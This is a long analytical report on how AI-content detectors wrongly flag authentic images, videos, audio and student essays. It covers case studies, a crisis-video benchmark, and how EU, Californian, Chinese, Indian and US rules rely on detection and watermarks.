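Errors can also fall disproportionately on one group of people. According to *TRIED*, anlen and Wojciak's framework for evaluating detection tools, experts working with the human rights organisation WITNESS found that the datasets behind popular detectors consisted largely of white faces. The paper says that detectors were more likely to label content showing other groups as fake. Too few dark-skinned faces in the training data would be a case of domain shift. Skin tone would be a spurious cue only if it also differed between the real and fake training examples,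 which the paper doesn't establish.

### Authentic photographs of the Iran war

For NewsGuard's *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) tested five commercial tools on 15 authentic images related to the US-Iran war. They also had AI programs edit each image twice, once to improve the lighting and blur the background, and once to change the meaning, for example by adding a missile strike. The table shows how many images each tool classified as AI-generated.

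| Tool | Authentic | Lightly edited | Heavily edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| AI or Not | 1 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Hive | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 9 or 11 of 15 |
| Sightengine | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

(The article gives Hive's last result as both nine images and 73%, which would be eleven.)

The two tools with no false positives missed the most heavily edited images, so a newsroom that chose a tool only because it never flagged authentic photographs could publish more doctored ones. The sample is also tiny. A tool that wrongly flags 15% of authentic photographs would flag none in a sample of 15 about 9% of the time.

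ZeroGPT's chief executive blamed resizing, compression, blur and unusual lighting for such errors, and the heads of ScamAI and AI or Not pointed to low resolution or poor quality. These are plausible spurious cues, but the audit didn't test them. At least one tool disagreed with the others on 35 of the 45 images, so there is little sign that a single cue caused errors in all of them.

The best-known wrong verdict of the war concerned a video of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in a café. He posted it in March 2026 to counter rumours that he was dead. Hive rated it 96.9% likely to be AI-generated, and social media users cited this as proof of his death. The café posted other images of the visit, and PolitiFact matched the café's interior to the video. GetReal Security, a detection company, found no sign of AI in the picture or sound.

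Blachez and colleagues suspect that background blur from a filter or light edit misled Hive. This is plausible, but Hive didn't answer their questions. Applying the same blur to other authentic videos would show whether it raises Hive's score.

### Compressed footage and missing languages

WITNESS runs the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which connects journalists and fact-checkers with forensic experts. In *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection*, Wojciak and anlen (2025) describe a video from Georgia submitted in court as evidence against protesters. The Force's analysis flagged the video as AI, which the experts attributed to two ordinary edits, blurred sections and a red circle drawn around a key area. This case has the clearest evidence of a spurious cue among WITNESS's cases, but that evidence rests on the experts' judgement. Wojciak and anlen report no test of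 the video without the edits.

The table adds other wrong verdicts from *TRIED* and a 2024 test from Reuters Institute's *Spotting the deepfakes in this year of elections*.

| Item | Wrong verdict | Was a spurious cue the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Video from a Georgian court case | Flagged as AI | Plausible (blurring and a red circle) |
| Recording of Ghana's president | Flagged as AI until human experts overruled the tool | Not established |
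| Original of a doctored photograph from Mexico | Flagged as manipulated by one public tool | Not established |
| Video of a former chief minister of Yangon, Myanmar | Flagged as fake by online tools | Not established |
| Deepfake of Barack Obama | Passed as real after testers lowered the resolution and cut the end | Not established; the edits may have removed real evidence |

In other cases, the tools gave no firm answer. *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media* (anlen, 2025) describes a leaked walkie-talkie recording from Sudan's civil war. The detectors had never been trained on such audio, and the analysts reported low confidence. Some tools couldn't analyse a Cambodian recording because they didn't support Khmer. The experts also blamed missing training data for poor accuracy on Bolivian Spanish and Libyan Arabic. Domain shift explains these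 cases without assuming that the detectors also relied on a shortcut.

Human review was weakest in some of the same cases. When the experts didn't know the language or the local context, they had to rely on the tools alone and couldn't spot false positives.

### Students accused of using AI

In autumn 2024 the detector Turnitin rated an essay by Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, as 100% AI-generated. Newsday reports that he had worked on it with a tutor from the university's programme for students with disabilities, and that two other detectors classified it as human-written. The university found him responsible anyway and sent him to a plagiarism workshop. He sued, and in January 2026 a judge ordered the university to clear his record, calling its decision "without valid basis and devoid of reason". His family spent six figures on legal costs.

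The judge faulted the university for not considering the two contrary results. The same official had also decided both the case and the appeal, according to LCW's *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record* (2026). The ruling doesn't explain Turnitin's score, so its cause is unknown. The other two detectors' results don't show who wrote the essay either, because a detector that misses a lot of AI text would also have labeled it human.

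Bergin (2025) reports that Australian Catholic University accused about 6,000 students of misconduct in 2024, mostly of using AI, and that many had done nothing wrong. One nursing student learned of the accusation while applying for graduate jobs. According to Y94 (2025), the investigation took six months, during which her transcript was marked "results withheld". The university called the 6,000 figure substantially overstated but said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals. It stopped using Turnitin's AI detector in March 2025.

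That quarter isn't a false positive rate, because some referrals may not have come from the detector, some students whose cases were dismissed may have used AI without leaving enough proof, and some innocent students may have failed to clear their names. The figures also don't show whether the mistakes had a common cause, such as predictable wording that may have led detectors to wrongly flag non-native writers' work.

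An investigation can be hard on a student even when the case is dismissed. The University of Western Australia's *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* describes a study of 22 students who had been investigated for any kind of misconduct.

### Errors in watermark checks

Some wrong verdicts come from the software around a checking tool. Google lets people ask its chatbot Gemini whether a file has a SynthID watermark. In January 2026 The Intercept (2026) asked three times about one doctored image that the White House had posted and got three different answers. Lead Stories (2026) found that earlier files in a chat could affect the answer about a later one. After checking an image without a watermark, Gemini failed to find the watermark in a video that had one. Lead Stories suspects that the error came from the way Google built the check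 into a chatbot. If so, a spurious cue was not the cause. A low false positive rate for the watermark check doesn't protect users if the chatbot misreports the result.

Google updated its tool in October 2026 after Full Fact (2026) found that the tool had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who posted them said the images weren't. The update alone doesn't show whether a spurious cue was involved.

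Chatbots also miss fakes when people ask them whether a picture is real. In another Full Fact trial, most of the models tested misidentified an AI-generated image of a damaged cabin window on a Ryanair flight as real. The cause of that error is unknown.

### A test on crisis videos

These cases can't show how often detectors fail, because people tend to report the striking errors. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, August 2026) tests detectors more systematically. Its benchmark, RA-Bench, has 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other major events, and 16,056 fakes from nine generators. Each fake starts from the first frame of a real clip, so the two show the same scene.

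The researchers encoded every clip in H.264 to remove one easy cue, but others remained. The generated clips kept their original frame rates and resolutions, and they were at most about 8 seconds long, while the real clips averaged 10 seconds. Detectors could have exploited these differences, but hardly any of them scored well.

Seven conventional detectors had AUCs of 68–99% in earlier tests, but on RA-Bench their average AUC was between 44% and 57%, depending on the generator. With thresholds that flagged 5% of the real clips, they caught on average only 3–8% of the fakes. At those rates, a flagged video is hardly more likely to be fake than any other.

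General-purpose AI models did little better. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with a balanced accuracy of about 63%, while GPT-5.5 caught only 3–4% of the fakes because it labeled almost everything real.

One fine-tuned detector, Skyra, at first seemed stronger, with a balanced accuracy of 68.5%. It examines 16 frames from each clip, each with a timestamp. Skyra caught 96% of one generator's clips when they all lasted about five seconds, compared with 34% when their lengths varied. Its detection rate was 48.6 percentage points higher for fakes whose last timestamp was exactly 5.00 seconds than for other fakes. When the researchers replaced the timestamps with frame numbers and left the pictures unchanged, the gap fell to 1.5 points. That final timestamp was correlated with the real-or-fake label in Skyra's training data, so there is strong evidence that Skyra used it as a shortcut.

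Without the time labels, Skyra's balanced accuracy fell to 54.4%. Its detection rate hardly changed, but its false positive rate rose from 13% to 45%. The labels had apparently been helping it classify real clips correctly.

### What sharing did to accuracy

People usually see a crisis video after others have reposted it. To imitate reposting, the researchers made the same changes to 150 of the real clips and their matching fakes. They converted each clip to another codec and back, halved its width and height, reduced its frame rate to 8 frames per second and added a made-up news badge. The table gives the average share of fakes that the fine-tuned detectors caught.

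| Processing | Fakes caught |
|---|---|
| None | 46.0% |
| Re-encoded | 29.9% |
| Re-encoded, with a news badge | 14.0% |
| Re-encoded at half the size | 7.9% |
| All four changes | 1.4% |

The averages cover only three models, two of them tested both with times and with frame numbers. The researchers also simulated the processing instead of uploading videos to real platforms, which may alter videos more or less than the simulation did.

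After all four changes, the balanced accuracy implies that these detectors flagged about 7% of the real videos, roughly five times the share of fakes they flagged, so a flag had become weak evidence that a video was real.

The badge had the most suspicious effect. It halved the share of fakes that the detectors caught, but it also cut false positives from 21% to 12%. If the badge covered traces of AI, that could explain the missed fakes, but not why the detectors flagged fewer real videos. They probably treated the badge as a sign of real news footage. The red circle in the Georgian video seems to have had the opposite effect, so investigators can't assume that overlays always push a verdict in the same direction.

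### How wrong verdicts help people deny real events

When a detector wrongly flags authentic evidence as AI-generated, anyone who wants to dismiss that evidence can quote a precise-looking score. Oman Observer's *What's real anymore?* reports that other tools contradicted Hive's result on the Netanyahu video, but conspiracy theorists cited the result that suited them.

Disagreement between detectors makes it easier to discredit authentic content. ScamAI alone flagged six of NewsGuard's 15 authentic images, so someone who wanted to discredit the images could have found a supporting verdict for at least six. If five tools each had an independent false positive rate of 5%, at least one would flag an authentic item about 23% of the time. Independent errors make false alarms rarer for an investigator who requires the tools to agree, but they also give a dishonest user more chances to find one.

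People can deny real events without any detector. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) describes a photograph of freshly dug graves after a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Some opposition accounts called the photograph AI-generated, but later checks confirmed it was authentic. In Ghana, a vice-presidential candidate dismissed a video of his own speech as a deepfake, although it showed a large crowd and a sign language interpreter from several angles.

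Human viewers also use unreliable cues. Novak (2025), in *The Rise of AI Is Making Life Even Harder for Real People*, interviewed Saeed Ismail, a young man in Gaza who was raising money online to feed his family. Social media users decided he was AI-generated because a blanket in his photograph had misspelt words on it. Image generators often garble text, but the text on cheap blankets is often misspelt too.

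These cases don't show how many people such denials persuade. Wojciak and anlen write that the mislabelling of authentic content is growing faster than AI manipulation, but they give no figures. To measure how much detectors contribute, researchers would have to show randomly assigned groups the same authentic video with a false verdict, a correct one or none, and then ask whether they believe the video.

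### Using detectors to decide what to check

The calculation at the start of this section also provides the best argument for keeping detectors. If the platform's staff check the 585 flagged videos, they find 90 fakes, compared with about six if they check 585 videos at random. A flag that is right 15% of the time is far too unreliable to justify punishing someone, but it is a good reason to look more closely. The platform can then set the detector's threshold based partly on how many items its staff have time to check.

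This kind of triage works only if the detector does better than chance on the material it will receive. On RA-Bench's reposted videos, staff who followed the fine-tuned detectors' alarms would have found fewer fakes than by checking at random. A newsroom should therefore first test a detector on authentic clips from its own contributors, in their languages and from their usual phones and messaging apps, and on fakes sent through the same apps. It can then use these clips to set the threshold, because the right threshold can differ greatly between collections. Staff also need to check some unflagged items to find what the detector misses.

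Reviewers need evidence beyond the clip. In RA-Bench's human study, viewers labelled 23% of the real clips as generated. All five reviewers called 633 of the generated videos real, and Gemini detected only 34% of these, compared with 50% of a comparable mix of fakes. An editor who only watches a clip that Gemini has judged real may therefore repeat its mistake. For war footage, anlen and Wojciak recommend satellite images, witness testimony and other recordings of the same event. For an essay, a teacher could look at drafts or ask the student to explain the argument.

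Leaked audio is harder to verify because a private phone call may have no other witnesses and reverse image search doesn't work on audio. A detector may then be the main source of evidence, but experts can still compare the voice with authentic recordings. In one case, a native Spanish-speaking linguist used grammar and speech rhythms to help confirm a supposed recording of Bolivia's former president Evo Morales.

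Human review sometimes isn't possible. When a human rights group submitted extremely graphic footage, some of the Force's experts chose not to watch it and relied on several tools, which gave consistent results. That agreement is weaker evidence if the tools might share a spurious cue. If nobody can tell whether they do, and there is no other evidence, the safest answer is "inconclusive".

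## How far can laws and platform rules rely on detection?

Most laws on AI-generated content require companies to mark what their systems generate or to read marks already in a file, so they don't depend on detectors. Some also expect platforms to infer that unmarked content came from AI, which is what detectors do. Spurious cues can make that inference unreliable. They affect marking and mark-reading only where marks and detectors interact, for example when a detector learns to treat a watermark as a sign of a fake.

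| Rules | Who must detect what | Method | Maximum error rate | Independent test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50, with its code of practice | AI providers, their own output | Reading their own marks; inference is optional | None | Optional |
| California AI Transparency Act | Large AI providers, their own images, video and audio | Not fixed, but the tool must report any origin data it finds | None | Not required |
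| The same Act, from January 2027 | Large platforms, origin data in uploads | Reading standard marks | None | Not required |
| China's labelling measures | Platforms, AI-generated uploads | Reading metadata, then user declarations, then visible labels or other traces | None | Not required |
| India's rules on synthetic media | Large social media platforms, false declarations by users | "Technical measures", which can include automated tools | None | Not required |

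### The EU requires marks and tools that read them

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that offer generative AI systems, to mark their output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as AI-generated. This requirement has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026, a grace period that has just ended. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026).

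In non-binding guidelines, the European Commission (2026) interprets "detectable" to mean that a provider should offer a means of detecting each kind of mark it uses, with results that people can read. This is narrower than requiring providers to build detectors that work without marks, which the word could also have meant.

The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) supplies the technical details. Signatories must put both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark in most audio, images and video. Plain text needs only a watermark because it can't carry metadata. Signatories must also offer a tool that checks for their marks, usually free of charge. The European Commission (2026), which assessed the code as adequate, reports that about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, including Anthropic, Google,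 Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Signing helps a company demonstrate compliance but doesn't create a legal presumption of it.

Under the code, detectors that work without a mark are optional because they were "not deemed mature enough" to meet the AI Act's quality requirements. A signatory that offers one may show its results only to verified experts. This caution seems right, given how badly detectors did on reposted crisis videos.

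Signatories to the code must measure the error rates of their mark-reading tools, both on content they have marked and on other content. They must also test the tools after compression, cropping, screenshots and deliberate attempts to remove or copy a mark. The code calls for "low" error rates but gives no number. Until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories may use their own, and they don't have to involve outside experts.

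Even low error rates can add up when people have to try many tools. If 50 providers each had an independent check with a false positive rate of 0.2%, about 10% of authentic files would trigger at least one. Real watermark checks may have much lower error rates, but the code doesn't guarantee this. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their tools work together. One option is a public signpost in the file that identifies the right tool, which would avoid most of the unnecessary checks.

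### Where the EU's marks and detectors could interfere

The code suggests using a detector to identify a provider's own content after someone has removed the marks. A detector trained on the provider's ordinary watermarked output may learn to rely on the watermark and then fail when it is missing, which is the only case the detector was built for. The provider can avoid this more easily than anyone else because it can generate training data without the watermark.

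Universal marking also makes other companies' detectors more likely to rely on watermarks as a shortcut. Resemble AI, whose PerTh watermark increased false positives in a commercial speech detector, has signed the code. The code's tests cover only the signatories' own tools, so they wouldn't reveal that another company's detector reacts to PerTh.

Detectors can also flag edits that may not need marking. The Commission's guidelines exempt many minor uses of AI, including noise reduction, small colour adjustments, obscured backgrounds and translations. In NewsGuard's test, three of the five tools flagged most of the authentic photographs that AI had only lightly edited, some of which might need no mark under the guidelines. A detector may correctly find traces of AI without showing whether the edit substantially changed the content, which is the legal question.

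The guidelines treat a student who uses AI for homework as a private user with no duty to label it, but the provider must still mark the text. If a signatory restricts access to its text-watermark checker, educational institutions are among the expert users who keep access. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic has explained how it will mark text from its chatbot Claude. A watermark check might eventually give teachers better evidence than a detector's score, but paraphrasing can weaken a text watermark, and a student could use a model that adds none.

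### European duties on platforms and on detectors themselves

Platforms that only pass on other people's content have no duty under Article 50 to label it, but the European Commission strongly encourages them to preserve marks and help users find them. The EU's Digital Services Act separately requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from AI-generated disinformation. The guidelines say that marks can help with this, but don't require platforms to run a detector on unmarked uploads.

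The AI Act regulates some detectors as products. Its list of high-risk systems includes those that police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence, which probably covers many deepfake detectors in criminal investigations. The list also includes systems that detect prohibited behaviour by students during tests, though it's less clear whether this covers software that checks coursework.

Developers of high-risk systems must examine their training data for biases and declare the system's accuracy. These duties could require a developer to look for spurious cues, at least those that harm a particular group of people. But the European Union postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems on this list.

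### California's detection tools recognise only their makers' content

The *California AI Transparency Act*, which took effect on 2 August 2026, requires AI providers with more than a million monthly users to offer a free "AI detection tool". The tool must let people assess whether the provider's own system created or altered an image, video or audio file, and must show any data it finds about the system that made the file. The law doesn't cover text, so it gives teachers no way to check essays.

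The name could mislead users. If someone uploads a picture from one company's generator to another company's tool, the tool can correctly find nothing, and the user may conclude that the picture is a photograph. Before the governor signed the latest amendment, Crowell & Moring's *California's AI Transparency Act May Be Amended to Regulate Social Media Platforms* warned that such tools could create a false sense of security.

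In August 2026 California's legislature was considering Senate Bill 1000, which would replace the detection tool with a "disclosure verification tool", according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). The new name more accurately describes a tool that reads marks. The bill would also extend the law to smaller providers. Another pending bill, AB 2713, would revise large platforms' duties to display and preserve origin data.

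From 1 January 2027, California's AI Transparency Act requires large platforms to check uploads for origin data that follows widely adopted standards. Some makers of cameras and other recording devices will have their own duties in 2028. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, according to AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*. The law doesn't require platforms to guess where an unmarked video came from, so a platform can comply fully and still show nothing for a fake if someone removed its marks before uploading it.

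### China and India ask platforms to go further

China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, are the clearest case of a law that allows inference. A platform first checks the file's metadata for a mark and, if it finds one, labels the content as AI-generated. If there is no mark but the user declares that AI made the content, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a mark nor a declaration but the platform finds a visible AI label or "other traces" of generation, it must label the content as *suspected* AI-generated.

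The word "suspected" indicates uncertainty but not how much. If fakes are rare on a platform, most of these labels may be on authentic videos. The measures set no maximum error rate and don't specify which traces count, so a platform could treat a codec's artifacts or a missing silence as grounds for suspicion. Someone could also add a generator's logo to a genuine video to get it labelled, although the measures prohibit forging labels.

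India's rules on "synthetically generated information" took effect in February 2026. Large social media platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic and use technical measures to verify the answer. The rules exempt routine editing and compression that don't materially change the content. Metadata can contradict a false declaration, but if a file has no mark, a platform has little except a detector to check the declaration with.

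A platform that knowingly fails to act on unlabelled synthetic content risks losing its protection from liability for users' posts. Platforms face no similar penalty for labelling an authentic video as synthetic. This seems likely to push them towards low detection thresholds, which catch more fakes but also produce more false positives.

### What platforms do with a wrong label

Large platforms had begun to combine these methods before most of the laws applied. In February 2024 Meta said it would label images when it found standard marks from other companies' generators, and that it was developing classifiers for content without marks. YouTube asks creators to disclose realistic synthetic content and has said it may add a label itself if they don't. Neither company gave a false positive rate in these announcements.

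Meta's best-known problem with AI labels arose from metadata. In 2024, photographers complained that Facebook and Instagram had labelled real photographs "Made with AI" when the photographers had only retouched them. Their editing software had recorded the use of an AI tool in the metadata, and Meta's software applied a label that implied AI had made the whole picture. More accurate detection wouldn't have helped, because Meta's software had read the metadata correctly. Meta changed the wording to "AI info" and later made the label less prominent on content that AI had only edited.

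A person whose authentic post gets a wrong label has uneven legal protection. Under the Digital Services Act, users can challenge a platform's decision to remove a post or reduce its visibility, and the platform can't decide the complaint by automated means alone. It's less clear whether this right covers a label that has no other consequence. The EU code asks signatories to review substantiated reports of wrong labels, but only for content they generated or manipulated with AI themselves, so a photographer whose picture a platform's detector has flagged would have to contest the label some other way.

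### The Workado case and what a score can prove

The US Federal Trade Commission has challenged Workado's claim that its AI Content Detector was 98% accurate. According to the Commission's 2025 complaint, independent testing found an accuracy of 53% on general-purpose text. Workado had marketed the tool for a broad range of writing, but the underlying model was trained to work on academic text. The final order, approved in August 2025, requires the company to have competent and reliable evidence for any claim about the tool's effectiveness.

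Domain shift could explain the whole gap. The complaint doesn't show that the model had learned a spurious cue, and the Commission didn't need to prove that it had. Under either explanation, the detector is unreliable for a buyer who checks blog posts.

The case shows that a poor benchmark score on the kind of material a company says its product can handle gives a regulator strong evidence against the company's claim. A good score is much weaker evidence for the claim, because it may depend on a spurious cue, as RoBERTa's did on the SemEval abstracts.

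Accuracy alone can also hide false positives. Suppose a vendor tests a detector on 900 AI texts and 100 human ones. If the detector flags every AI text and 20 of the human ones, its accuracy is 98%, even though it wrongly flagged one in five human texts. A regulator therefore needs the counts for each class, the detector's threshold and version, and the source of the test texts. Even then, the score applies only to that version on that kind of text.

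### Evidence in US courts

Federal courts have no special rule for evidence that may be a deepfake. The judiciary's advisory committee has drafted one, Rule 901(c), and kept it in reserve. A party challenging an item would first have to offer enough evidence for a court to find that AI fabricated it. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic.

A party would naturally offer a detector's score at the first step. If courts accepted any positive score, a litigant could run several detectors on an authentic recording and submit only the one result that flagged it. Judges could guard against this by asking which other detectors the party tried and whether the result stays the same when the file format changes.

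A separate proposal, Rule 707, would apply the reliability standard for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. The rule seems to cover a detector's verdict. The judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. On the usual timetable, it could take effect in December 2027 at the earliest. The standard requires that the method be reliable and that it be applied reliably to the case, so a benchmark score from clean studio recordings shouldn't be enough to support a verdict on a compressed voice message.

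### Requirements for detectors used in enforcement

The experiments suggest five requirements for any detector whose verdict can lead to a penalty or a public label.

| Requirement | Already law or in an official code | Proposed by others | Inferred from the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report how verdicts change when one property changes | In the EU code, for mark readers only | Intervention tests by researchers | A duty to report them for detectors |
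| Report false positives by channel and group | In part: the Digital Services Act requires accuracy figures for automated moderation, by language for the largest platforms | Researchers at Pindrop advise measuring each detector's bias before trusting it | Rates for each codec, device and route of sharing |
| Set the threshold on local material | No | Recalibration tests by video researchers | A duty to do so before enforcement |
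| Test with common watermarks | No | Müller and Debus recommend a separate watermark check | A joint test before sale and after updates |
| Offer an appeal | In part: the Digital Services Act, for removal and reduced visibility | Human review, as WITNESS's experts practise it | The same right for labels and accusations in schools |

The EU code's list of changes is a good start for intervention results. A detector's vendor could apply those changes to authentic items and fakes and report the results for each group separately, so that a bias like that of the image detector AIDE would be visible.

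Measuring a detector's false positive rate for each channel requires a fair number of recordings. If a detector flags none of 300 authentic recordings, its false positive rate on similar recordings is probably below about 1% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). A bank with ten common channels would need 3,000 verified recordings to reach that level of assurance for each. It would also need to break down the results separately by customers' accents or languages.

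An institution can easily calibrate a detector locally if it has authentic material of its own. A stricter threshold can make a weak detector miss most fakes, so the institution should also report how many the detector still catches. If that number is very low, the institution has good reason not to use the detector.

Joint testing is harder, because an evaluator needs authentic files with each watermark added, and companies may not release the software that adds them. The EU code may solve this, because signatories must give market authorities access, on a reasoned request, to both their marking tools and the tools that read the marks. An authority could then make pairs of marked and unmarked recordings to test other companies' detectors, if the law allows it to use its access for that purpose.

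An appeal is little use if the accused person can't see what produced the verdict. For mark readers, the code requires a downloadable, digitally signed result that lists the file, the tool and the time of the check. An accused student should get at least that, plus the score, the threshold and the detector's version. Someone other than the original decision-maker should then weigh the other evidence, which didn't happen at Adelphi University.

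### Objections to these requirements

The most practical objection is cost. A small vendor may struggle to collect thousands of verified items, and a school certainly will. But detector buyers could share test results, just as the EU code already lets companies that use another provider's marking system rely on that provider's results. Buyers would still need a smaller local test, because a school can't learn from other people's data how a detector treats its own students' essays. The amount of proof required should also depend on what happens after a flag. A newsroom that uses a detector only to choose which clips to check first needs less proof than a university that suspends students.

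Vendors could also object that publishing a detector's weaknesses helps people evade it. This is a serious problem for some results. Fraudsters could directly use a finding that adding half a second of silence makes synthetic speech pass. Such details could go to the regulator and the vendor first, with time for a fix, which is how researchers often handle security flaws. False positive rates by channel are less useful to attackers and matter more to people who might be wrongly accused, so they are easier to publish. Secrecy also protects detectors less than vendors may hope, since anyone with access can submit altered files and see what changes the result.

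The hardest objection to answer is that test results for detectors go out of date. A generator released next month may make a detector's measured rate of missed fakes outdated, and a software update may change the detector itself. On its *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page, the European Commission promises a review of the code at least every two years, which is slow for this field. Annual certificates for detectors would also lag behind these changes.

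Measured false positive rates should stay accurate longer than measured detection rates, because phone codecs, cameras and the way people write change more slowly than generators. Vendors could test each update on the same set of authentic items, which takes little human work once the set exists. New generators would need separate tests. If a vendor can't keep up with this testing, enforcement rules should stop treating its detector's verdicts as current evidence.
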